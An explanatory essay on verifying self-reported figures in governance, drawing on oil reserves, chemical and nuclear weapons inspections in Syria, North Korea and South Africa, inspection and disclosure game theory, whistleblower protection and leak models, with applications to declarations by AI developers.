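# Checking self-reported figures in governance, and what leaks and whistleblowers add

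## What reported figures are and what it means to check them

In January 2006 Kuwait's official oil reserves stood at about 99 billion barrels. The trade newsletter Petroleum Intelligence Weekly had seen internal records of the state-run Kuwait Oil Company that put the remaining oil at about 48 billion barrels, of which only 24 billion were fully proven (Resilience, *Kuwait oil reserves only half official estimate-PIW*, 2006). The company's chairman did not think the lower number was accurate (Dawn, *Kuwait casts doubt on accuracy of PIW reserves*).

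Kuwait's official number is a self-reported figure, meaning a number that an actor supplies about its own resources, output or abilities. Governments report growth, inflation, debt, emissions and weapons stocks. Companies report profits and reserves, and AI developers report what their models can do and how much computing went into them. A self-reported figure becomes a declaration when the actor gives it formally to a regulator, a treaty body or investors. Important decisions can then depend on it. The European Union applies its deficit limits to figures that its members calculate, and access to some international aid depends on national income per head, which the recipients' own statistical offices estimate. Checking a declaration means comparing it with evidence that the actor did not shape, which is often scarce.

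### Why regulators depend on the people they regulate

Producing the numbers again from scratch would usually cost too much. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) lists the offices behind a single statistic, a country's balance of payments (its record of transactions with the rest of the world): customs, ports, immigration, tax, banking and insurance regulators, the central bank and several more. No outside body could repeat that work every quarter. This means, as Aragão and Linsi point out, that the only organisations with the raw data answer to the governments that want the results to look good.

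Inspectors who can do their own counting still need access to the sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, has sent teams to suspected sites in Syria since March 2025. It withdrew its staff on 17 March 2026 as security in the region worsened, and did not send another team to undeclared sites until May, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

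The larger obstacle with AI is secrecy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to declare under a treaty, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, and data on training and use. These are most of what a developer owns that is worth stealing, so Baker, Kulp and colleagues want declarations made and checked through technology that keeps the contents hidden. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even the location or size of a data centre could reveal something strategic. So for now regulators mostly receive what developers choose to write down. The Board holds that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that unverified results from developers'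 tests of their own models provide "very little confidence" by themselves.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail on correctness, if what the actor declared is inaccurate, or on completeness, if the actor did not declare everything it should have.

Suppose a state declares 100 drums of a controlled chemical in three warehouses, with 50, 30 and 20 drums. Checking this is a finite job, since an inspector can drive to the three addresses, count the drums and test their contents. Sampling shortens the testing. If ten drums hold water instead of the chemical, opening 20 of the 100 at random gives her about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

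Now suppose the state keeps another 30 drums in a fourth building that it left off the list, so the list gives the inspector no clue where they are. If the country has 2,000 buildings that could hold the drums, searching 400 of them at random gives only a 20 per cent chance of finding the store, and a 95 per cent chance requires searching 1,900. The inspector checked a fifth of the drums in the first case and a fifth of the buildings in the second, with very different results. This is because a state that wants to gain much by falsifying declared drums has to falsify many of them, but it can keep all its undeclared drums in one building. The figure of 2,000 is also a guess, since the drums might be in a tunnel. An inspector can therefore prove a declaration incomplete by finding undeclared drums, but can't quite prove it complete, however many empty buildings they search.

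A total from another source would help the inspector a great deal. If the chemical's supplier told her that the state had bought 130 drums and used none, she would know that 30 were missing before she searched anywhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies this idea to AI, suggesting that a developer could show it had not trained a model above some limit by accounting for every job its data centres ran, until the operations in those jobs added up to the data centres' full capacity. This method cannot reveal an unlisted data centre, because both its operations and its capacity are missing from the totals. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the hidden use of a known computing cluster and the existence of a hidden cluster as separate problems, each needing its own check.

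Nuclear inspectors learned the same distinction from the discovery of Iraq's clandestine programme in 1991. Until then, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons, had spent two decades mostly checking declared material at declared facilities. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency now tries to detect three things in states with comprehensive agreements: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Absolute assurance is impossible, according to the glossary, and the agency aims for "credible assurances". According to an IAEA article, nobody can deal effectively with completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned. This is a problem because a state with something to hide has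 the least reason to cooperate.

Syria shows that verifying what a state declares does not establish that it declared everything. After joining the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, Syria declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW has verified that all of them were destroyed. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have also been destroyed. But the OPCW has information that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria listed may have been part of the programme, and in May 2026 its team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. After 12 years of work, the OPCW still could not accept the declaration as accurate and complete.

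The finds came only after the government that made the declaration fell in December 2024. Its successor gave inspectors access (UN News, 2026), and in November 2026 the head of the OPCW commended Syria's cooperation in destroying the old regime's weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an item from the Syrian state news agency. Cooperation may still not be enough, because a new government does not automatically know what the old one hid. Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW doubts that his country will ever manage a fully accurate declaration, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

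### Four ways a figure can mislead

The plainest case is a false number, where the author knows a better one but publishes something else. Argentina's consumer price index came close to this after 2007. A new team at the national statistics office first changed some of its sources and dropped foods with "abnormal" price movements. Eventually it excluded every price that had risen more than 15 per cent and replaced them with prices that officials had agreed with producers or distributors. Aragão and Linsi compared the index with two lower-profile ones, from Rosario and Santa Fe, which subnational agencies calculate independently. The three had moved closely together until 2007, when the national index began to diverge.

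A figure can also be true under a convenient definition. According to JPT's *Petroleum reserves*, some members of the oil producers' group OPEC, including Venezuela, report official reserves that apparently include undiscovered oil. Official definitions leave room for choice even in countries with excellent statistics. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation in which the value of foreigners' direct holdings in unlisted Danish companies ranged from 22 to 156 per cent of Denmark's economic output, depending on which internationally accepted method the statistician used. A government can go further by keeping the method but rearranging its payments so that the correctly calculated result looks better.

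Some reported figures are honest estimates with a wide error range. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, puts methane from fossil fuel operations at 124 million tonnes a year and acknowledges that uncertainty remains high. AI developers are in a similar position with some properties of their own models, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers hard for them to verify directly. Such estimates can mislead when the headline omits the error range. An official under pressure can also pick the end of a wide range that suits the minister and feel that this is not quite lying.

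The last way is omission, where each number on the page may be right and the misleading part is what never reached the page.

These call for different checks. Measuring again exposes a false number, but an inspector who uses the same convenient definition will get the same answer, so she has to read the method. If the margin of error is wide, a second measurement may narrow it without showing that anyone did anything wrong. Finding an omission requires a search or an outside total for comparison. Aragão and Linsi found that outright falsification was rare in the three episodes they studied, in Argentina, Brazil and Greece, while guesses, choices of method and rearranged payments were more common. Their findings suggest that someone who looks only for lies will miss many other problems, but we can infer little from them about how often governments manipulate figures in general, because they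 picked well-known scandals.

### Which way the error runs

Random errors should fall on both sides of the true value. When errors keep favoring whoever reports the figure, incentive is a likely explanation, and the direction of the error is often predictable. Companies tend to overstate reserves to impress investors, as Shell did with its oil reserves before 2004, and officials tend to overstate growth to meet targets. Emissions and regulated weapons tend to be underreported.

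The literature that Aragão and Linsi review fits this reasonably well. Studies comparing Chinese provincial growth figures with electricity data suggest that the provinces overstate their growth. EU members tend to under-report their deficits. Argentina had an unusually concrete reason to understate inflation, because by 2007 the interest on 39 per cent of its public debt was linked to the inflation index. The income figures of developing countries bunch around the thresholds that decide access to aid, so a government that would like to raise such a figure before an election may have reason to lower it for a lender. Most of the biases are modest, however, and not all are in the expected direction. One study using satellite images of night-time lights indicated that China's national growth figures may be too low.

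Methane figures are harder to interpret. The IEA's *Energy-related methane emissions have still not reached a definitive peak* estimates global energy-related emissions at about 80 per cent above the total that countries report to the UN climate convention. An incentive to under-report could explain this gap. But the gap is narrowest in Europe, where countries report regularly and some producers use measured data. This suggests that part of the shortfall elsewhere comes from not measuring, since a leak that no one has looked for is counted as zero in the inventory, whatever the compiler's motives.

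An AI developer has reasons to overstate some figures and understate others, depending on who reads them. Investors pay more for a stronger model, so the developer is tempted to overstate capability to them. A regulator may attach duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) names the EU's AI Act among the rules that require reporting above a compute threshold, and a developer near the threshold gains by underreporting. If a regulator attached duties to dangerous capabilities instead, the developer would have reason to understate those too. These are inferences from incentives, not evidence against any particular company, but a checker can use them to decide whether to look first for overstatement or understatement.

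### Evidence from outside and from inside

Independent evidence is evidence whose errors do not depend on the declarant or on the other evidence in use. A second publication of a number adds no support if it merely copies the first. The *Kuwait Country Analysis Brief* (2005), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, lists 99.0 billion barrels of "proven" oil, but this supports Kuwait's official figure only if the agency had some source other than Kuwait. Independence matters because it lets weak checks add up. If two checks each miss a hidden warehouse one time in five, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it one time in 25. If both rely on the same faulty map, they may both miss it as often as one time in five.

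Often the checker cannot measure a quantity directly and has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Cooling capacity can stand in for computing power, since nearly all the electricity that chips draw turns into heat that the building must get rid of. Electricity use and night-time lights both stand in for economic growth, and the Chinese studies show that the two can disagree. A proxy adds its own error, because other factors can change it without changing the quantity it stands in for.

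Other evidence comes from inside the government or organisation being checked. A leak is the unauthorised release of internal documents or data. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public. A defector is an insider who leaves a state's service for another country and tells what they know. The boxes of papers that Syria's new authorities gave the OPCW in early 2026 may hold the same sort of information, but they don't count as a leak or as evidence from a whistleblower or defector, because the government itself handed them over.

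Insiders and internal documents can provide information that instruments cannot. The comparison with Rosario and Santa Fe shows how far Argentina's index was distorted, but not who wanted it distorted. To find that out, Aragão and Linsi relied on court documents and on Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index until the government pushed her out in January 2007. She described how a senior official had pressed her staff for the addresses of the shops where they collected prices, presumably so that he could pressure the shopkeepers. Internal documents may also contain the estimate that an organisation uses for its own decisions, as the Kuwaiti records apparently did. They can also reveal that an undeclared site exists, so that the inspector does not have to check 2,000 buildings.

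Measurement, by contrast, gives a physical quantity at a known date, and a second party can repeat it. It doesn't depend on an informant's motives or a document's authenticity, and it can reveal errors in a sincere internal estimate. Inspectors in Syria needed both kinds of evidence. Laboratory analysis found chemical warfare agents in decaying buried barrels, while documents and interviews with former weapons experts helped establish what other places had been used for. From this combined evidence, the OPCW judged that at least four of the sites it had visited may have belonged in Syria's declaration. But inspectors can measure only what is still there. At a location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the Syrian authorities had reported the site to the OPCW. Unless they turn up, inspectors can learn what was in them only from records or witnesses.

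## Theories of when a reported figure deserves belief

An observer who cannot measure a quantity can sometimes judge a reported figure by the incentives of whoever reported it. A company's reserve estimate deserves more belief if outsiders would probably catch a lie and the company would then lose heavily. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, makes this idea precise, but its conclusions depend on assumptions that real declarations often don't meet.

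### Disclosure of checkable facts

Suppose a company is selling an oil field worth $20 million, $50 million or $80 million. The company knows the value, but buyers know only that the three values are equally likely. The company can stay silent or publish a survey that buyers can check for free, but it cannot lie.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would offer the average, $50 million. A seller with the best field would do better by publishing the survey and getting $80 million. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has one of the two poorer fields and lower their offer to $35 million. Now the seller with the $50 million field gains by publishing too. That leaves only the worst field, so buyers offer a silent seller $20 million.

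Economists use the term "unravelling" for the argument that a truthful seller will disclose everything, because buyers assume that anything left out is bad. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with boxes of apples. A truthful seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, since with seven he would have promised seven and charged more. The argument works even for a monopolist who will never see the customer again. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who chooses which data to show a buyer, and suggested that the same approach could model a regulated firm and its regulator. If this held for declarations, a regulator would only have to punish lies and treat every blank as the worst possible number.

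The argument fails if nobody can check the claims. The seller with the worst field would then announce $80 million like everyone else, and buyers would ignore the announcements and offer $50 million. Grossman's partial remedy is a warranty. A buyer may be unable to check how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down. A seller who refuses to cover breakdowns therefore gives buyers reason to expect them. The seller of an oil field could similarly promise a refund for every claimed barrel that the field doesn't produce, though the promise is worth little if the seller may be bankrupt by then.

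Cost also limits unravelling. If the survey costs $20 million, the seller with the best field still publishes, because the $60 million left after costs is more than buyers would offer a silent seller. The seller with the middle field would keep only $30 million by publishing but can get $35 million by staying silent, so buyers cannot tell the middle field from the worst one.

Buyers must also know that the seller has something to withhold. Milgrom assumes that they can detect any withholding, but a developer that publishes no result for a dangerous capability may never have run the test. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, and finds that the seller then shows the most favourable pieces. An AI developer that runs 50 tests and publishes the ten best scores does the same. Readers can assume that the other 40 scores were no better than the worst published one only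 if they know that 50 tests were run.

In both models, the audience also agrees on what counts as good news. Investors and regulators may read the same training compute figure in opposite ways, so a blank could mean that the number is too low for investors or too high for regulators.

Penalties for withholding information do not necessarily increase disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages for concealing an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation for anything hidden will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent.

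### Inspections and penalties

When an authority learns too little from silence and unchecked claims, it can send inspectors. The theory of how often inspections are needed grew out of arms control studies in the 1960s. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. In the basic game, an inspector cannot check everything, and the person reporting may gain from a false report.

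Call the gain from an undetected false report g and the penalty for a detected one f. The inspector comes with probability p, and an inspection detects a false report with probability d. An honest report earns nothing extra. A false one goes undetected with probability 1 − pd, so on average it earns

(1 − pd)g − pd·f.

This is zero or less, and cheating does not pay, when pd ≥ g/(g + f).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the overall chance of detection must be at least 10/50, or 0.2. If an inspection catches a false report half the time, the probability of an inspection must be at least 0.4. Raising the penalty to 90 would halve the inspections needed. But if the penalty were only 5, the chance of detection would have to be about 0.67, and even constant inspections would only bring it to 0.5.

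Incomplete declarations are harder to deter because d is low. With the original gain and penalty, an inspector looking for a single hidden store would have to search a fifth of the country's buildings every time just to make the cheat break even.

The model also explains why some cheating may persist. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies it to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The right checking rate is the fare divided by the fine, so with a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would check one passenger in 20. Some passengers still travel without paying, because if everyone paid, the operator would collect no fines and have reason to cut the checks. In equilibrium, the fines just cover the cost of the checks. Munich's actual checking rate was close to the one given by the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought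 in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, who also took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled.

Inspectors can do better by committing in advance to how they will inspect. Avenhaus considers arms inspections that sometimes raise false alarms, which harm both sides. If the inspector decides each time whether to inspect, complete honesty is unstable, because she would prefer not to inspect an honest state, which could then cheat safely. If she instead credibly announces that she will always inspect, with tests of a stated sensitivity, she can choose a sensitivity at which the state has no reason to cheat.

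All this requires numbers that an inspector rarely has. She can only guess what a government would gain from a hidden weapons programme, and the penalty may depend on whether other governments are willing to impose one. The basic model also assumes that inspectors report what they find, but the environmental auditors in a well-known experiment in Gujarat, India, often did not.

A large penalty can work better with a discount for those who come forward. Suppose violators pay 40 if the authority catches them, which happens one time in five, so the expected penalty is 8. Under the scheme in Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), anyone who reports their own violation would pay 8, or slightly less, for certain. The average penalty stays the same, so deterrence does too, but the authority no longer has to examine those who confess. If 300 of 1,000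 firms violate the rule and confess, an authority that examines two in five of the remaining firms needs 280 examinations instead of 400. People who dislike risk also benefit because the payment is certain.

The discount for self-reporting has to reflect the violator's real chance of getting caught. Someone who has hidden a violation well enough to have only a 2 per cent chance of getting caught has an expected penalty of 0.8, and will not come forward to pay 8. Kaplow and Shavell add that people may underestimate their chance of getting caught, or not know that they have broken a rule, and that the discounts on offer are often too small. For declarations, the model supports leniency towards a state or company that corrects its own false figure, but the state that hides its violations best would need something close to an amnesty to come forward.

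### Combining several checks

A single check seldom settles whether a figure is false, but Bayes' rule can combine several. For each check, the rule multiplies the odds that the figure is false by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the check's result if the figure is false divided by its probability if the figure is true.

In a hypothetical set of 500 declarations, 100 are false and 400 are true, so the odds that any one is false are 1:4. A check flags 80 per cent of the false declarations and 20 per cent of the true ones, which gives a flag a likelihood ratio of four. The check therefore flags 80 false declarations and 80 true ones, and the odds that a flagged declaration is false are 1:1. A second, independent check with the same accuracy flags 64 of those 80 false declarations and 16 of the 80 true ones. The odds that a declaration with two flags is false are 4:1, a probability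 of 80 per cent.

If the second source copies the first, it flags the same 160 declarations and the odds stay at 1:1. Most real sources fall between copying and full independence. If the second source copies the first source half the time and checks for itself otherwise, it will repeat a correct flag 90 per cent of the time and a mistaken one 60 per cent of the time. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the probability that the figure is false rises from 50 to 60 per cent, rather than to the 80 per cent an independent source would give.

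A clean result is stronger evidence when the check was more likely to find a problem. A declaration that passes the first check has odds of 1:16 of being false, or about 6 per cent. Suppose instead that an inspector is looking for a hidden store, with the same starting odds of 1:4 that it exists, and has searched a fifth of the buildings without finding it. She had an 80 per cent chance of finding nothing even if the store exists, so its probability falls only from 20 to about 17 per cent.

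The arithmetic is reliable, but its inputs may not be. To know that a check flags 20 per cent of true declarations, someone must have tried it on declarations already known to be true. The ratio can also change once declarants learn how the check works. A government that knows which price series outsiders compare with its own can adjust both, and their agreement is then little evidence that either is accurate.

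### Reports that nobody can verify

An employee may know that a figure is false but have no document to prove it. In *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013) show why investigating an employer only when an employee complains can result in no complaints.

In one model, a manager decides whether to be corrupt, and an employee sees what he does and sends the authority a message. The manager never sees the message, but he sees whether the authority investigates. If the authority investigates only after complaints, he can infer from an investigation that the employee complained. He can therefore keep her quiet by threatening to punish her if an investigation ever happens, and because the threat works, he never has to carry it out.

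The authority can protect the employee by garbling its response, which means adding some randomness so that an investigation no longer proves that someone complained. Suppose it investigates after 60 per cent of complaints and in 1 per cent of cases without one. An investigation is then 60 times more likely if the employee complained, so a manager who began with even odds can be almost sure that she did. If the authority instead investigates 30 per cent of cases without a complaint, the ratio falls to two, and the manager can no longer be confident that she complained. To keep his threat credible, he would often have to punish an employee who had said nothing, which would also do him some harm.

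This protection requires investigating some honest managers, which is expensive, so it can make sense to leave some complaints uninvestigated. Investigating 60 per cent of cases with a complaint and 30 per cent of those without one hides the employee as well as rates of 100 and 50 per cent, with fewer needless investigations. The whistleblower programmes in some proposed AI treaties would also struggle to hide employees if inspectors visited a developer only after a complaint, because each visit would reveal that someone had complained.

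Chassang and Padró i Miquel also ask what an authority can learn from the number of complaints. Under a single policy it learns nothing for certain, because an absence of complaints may mean honest managers or frightened employees, and many complaints may come from employees with grudges. It can learn more by comparing two policies. Suppose the authority doubles both rates of investigation, from 30 and 15 per cent to 60 and 30 per cent. An investigation reveals as much about the employee as before, so in the model her message changes only if the manager's conduct does. If the share of employees who complain falls from 25 to 10 per cent, at least 15 per cent of managers were corrupt under the old policy, and at least 15 per cent are honest under the new one. The practical rule is to first make people safe enough to complain, then increase enforcement in proportion.

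Until 2004, Britain's accounting regulator investigated companies only after complaints, so a company under investigation could easily suspect its own auditor of having complained. The regulator then began to investigate some companies every year whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of four a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel treat this as anecdotal evidence, because European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

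An experiment at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer gives better evidence that garbling makes people more willing to report. According to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, researchers randomly assigned 2,245 workers to nine groups surveyed by telephone in different ways. In some groups, the system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. Researchers who know how many complaints the system adds can subtract them from the total. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, reports that garbling raised reporting of physical harassment by 290 per cent, from 1.5 per cent of workers to almost 6 per cent. Reports of threatening behaviour, which more workers had already been willing to mention, rose by only 45 per cent.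 The workers were describing what had happened to them, so the result may not apply to an engineer who knows that her employer has misstated a figure.

Heavier penalties, which help in the inspection game, can make insiders' reports less useful. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who may abuse several subordinates. If the punishment for a conviction far outweighs his gain from each offence, he becomes more reluctant to abuse a second person once he has abused one. Victims want to report only if others do, and each now has less reason to expect others to come forward. In the model, reports can become almost uninformative and abuse can become common. One remedy is to reduce the punishment.

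### The chance that a secret gets out

If a false figure needs many people's silence, the absence of any leak might seem to support it. Suppose N insiders know the secret, and each leaks at a constant rate p per year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within t years is

1 − exp(−Npt).

The product Npt is the expected number of leaks, and exp(−Npt) is the chance that none of them happens.

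Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to argue that large conspiracies cannot last. He estimated p from three exposed scandals: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the FBI's faulty forensic work, and the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. The lowest rate, from the surveillance case, was 4.09 leaks per million insiders per year. He counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as insiders, which lowered the estimate.

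The estimated chance of a leak depends heavily on the assumed annual rate per insider. For 1,000 insiders over five years, the chance is about 2 per cent at a rate of 4.09 per million, about 71 per cent at the FBI rate of 245 per million, and over 99 per cent at one per thousand.

Critics, including Robbins in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, soon attacked the mathematics. One of Grimes's graphs showed the chance that a secret had come out rising to 38 per cent after 29 years and then falling as the conspirators died. That fall is impossible because an insider's death cannot undo an earlier leak. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time, and acknowledged that the original was valid only for a constant number of insiders. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) pointed out that statistical models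 with changing risks had existed since 1972.

The correction does not change the results for a constant number of insiders. In these, Grimes treats the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks, so his rate can never exceed one a year. This is why his formula gives about 96 per cent, not 99, for 1,000 insiders with a leak rate of one per thousand. It also means that no secret can reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in less than about three years, even if millions of people know it. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes's later restatement of the model, treats the chance of a leak in the same way.

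A more serious problem is that Grimes could estimate p only from secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the ones that people notice. If 100 organisations each had one secret, 1,000 insiders and a true leak rate of 4.09 per million, about two of the secrets would come out within five years, typically after two or three. Someone who studied only those two, and assumed even odds of exposure by that time, would estimate a rate of roughly 280 per million, nearly 70 times too high. Grimes concedes that there may be some bias but thinks his generous counts of insiders more than make up for it, which nobody can test without knowing how many secrets remain hidden.

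The rate p is probably not a single constant. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that insiders betray a secret more readily when speaking out does them little harm and brings large rewards. Threats of retaliation should therefore lower p, and legal protection should raise it. Insiders also influence one another. Even if someone does speak out, the leak may not expose anything. The FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst, for example, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him.

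*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022) points out that the argument is particularly weak for small groups. If 20 people at an AI developer knew that a reported test score was false, the chance of a leak within five years would be only about 2 per cent, even at the FBI rate.

Bayes' rule shows how much five years without a leak should count in favour of a reported figure. If the figure initially has a 20 per cent chance of being false, and 1,000 people would know if it were, a rate of one leak per thousand insiders a year means that their silence cuts that chance to about 0.2 per cent. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance stays just under 20 per cent.

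## Checking declarations against their own accounts

A declaration usually contains several related numbers, and anyone who falsifies one has to adjust the others to match. A state that hides plutonium must also explain the fuel it came from, the waste it left and the dates the plant ran. Inspectors can compare these entries with each other without knowing the true total.

### North Korea's plutonium

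Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. To extract it, a plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, leaving waste that still contains traces of it. On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its initial report on its nuclear material. It said it had run one separation campaign, in spring 1990, at a plant in Yongbyon it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It said the campaign had produced about 100 grams of plutonium, which is too little for even a crude bomb. According to Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, the fuel came from damaged rods in a small reactor and reportedly held about 130 grams of plutonium. North Korea had recovered about 90 grams, and the rest had gone into the waste or the equipment.

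On paper, this gave a material balance in which inputs, outputs, losses and stocks added up. The inspectors tested whether the materials had the history that North Korea described. They took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped smears from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples and smears.

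One test showed when the separation had taken place. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, which are versions of the element with different masses. Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If a sample has A atoms of americium-241 for every P atoms of plutonium-241, the time in years since separation is roughly

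t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + A/P).

There are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241 one year after separation, 10 after two years and 16 after three. A single campaign in 1990 should have left residues of one age, but the smears indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another test compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so the mix of isotopes shows how long and how intensely the reactor irradiated the fuel. Chemical separation doesn't change this mix, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should match. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from that in the plutonium North Korea had presented. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, described the problem as two gloves that didn't fit, according to former inspectors in *The Path towards Strengthened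 Safeguards*, a set of recollections published by the US national laboratory PNNL.

North Korea replied that waste from a small separation in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the inspectors had not allowed for uneven irradiation inside the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few inconsistencies, but not the glove boxes. The 1975 work had taken place in another building, and construction of the Radiochemical Laboratory began only around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its account.

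If the waste came from different fuel than the declared plutonium did, the declaration omits the plutonium from that fuel. But the isotope ratios cannot show how much, because a smear left by ten grams can have the same ratios as one left by ten kilograms. The inspectors considered two possible sources. Extra fuel from North Korea's research reactor would have yielded at most a few tens of grams, while extra fuel from the larger reactor could have yielded several kilograms. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states only that the agency could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms". Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, goes further and concludes that North Korea had separated more than it reported.

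Albright used the reactor's capacity to estimate how large the missing amount of plutonium could be. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to unload between half and all of its 50 tonnes of fuel. The declared rods would have weighed only about 450 kilograms. The isotopes in the samples implied that each tonne of fuel held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, so the unloaded fuel would have held 7 to 14 kilograms. Fourteen kilograms might have been enough for one or two bombs, but no measurement showed that North Korea had unloaded that much fuel during the shutdown.

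Two further sources could have narrowed the range. One was the waste at two undeclared sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused access to the sites, calling them military, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other was the fuel still in the reactor. Inspectors wanted a few hundred rods from known positions to determine whether this was the original fuel from 1986, as North Korea said. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor so quickly that nobody could tell where each rod had been. It offered samples from the storage pond instead, but the inspectors declined because they could not settle the question with rods from unknown positions.

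In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the initial report, but it was never able to do so. In May 2008 North Korea gave an American envoy 18,822 pages of operating records for the reactor and the separation plant, according to Dawn. By then the records were up to 22 years old, and the fuel they described had long since left the reactor. The Arms Control Association expected both North Korea's plutonium declaration and the amount suggested by the records to be compared with the US intelligence community's estimate of the stockpile.

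The smears worked partly because North Korea didn't know what they could reveal. The former inspectors recall that the country allowed them voluntarily, before the agency had explained its new laboratory methods. A state making a declaration today knows about these methods, so to hide something it would have to clean its equipment or invent a history that fits the residues.

### South Africa's production records

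South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear weapons, melted down their highly enriched uranium and put the metal into storage before its agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991. Inspectors could establish whether the country's declaration was correct by weighing and testing the stored uranium. To judge whether it was complete, they had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever produced.

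Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant divides it into a small enriched portion and a large depleted one. All the uranium-235 that goes in should appear in one of the two portions or in the losses. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235 and produces 5 kilograms enriched to 90 per cent, which contain 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235. The remaining 995 kilograms should then contain 2.6 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.26 per cent. If the plant's instruments read 0.21 per cent instead, about half a kilogram appears to be missing. An error of 0.05 percentage points in measuring the depleted uranium can therefore look like the theft of about a tenth of the uranium-235 in the enriched product.

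Something like this seems to have happened in South Africa. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance of the pilot plant that had made the weapons material. The plant had accounted for its enriched uranium by the standards of the time, but it had no formal programme for checking its measurements of depleted uranium because the managers thought depleted uranium had little financial value. The inspectors also declined to use the plant's yearly figures for missing material because the figures were too uncertain.

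Inspectors turned to the operating records, which covered uranium flows, equipment downtime and, from 1980, electricity use. Many went back to the mid-1970s, although the agreement required South Africa to keep only five years' worth. Inspectors checked a random selection for consistency, examined periods when output had fluctuated, and found that the records agreed with each other and with the declared production. They then made four more visits and studied many thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. South Africa had helped by handing over technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its process.

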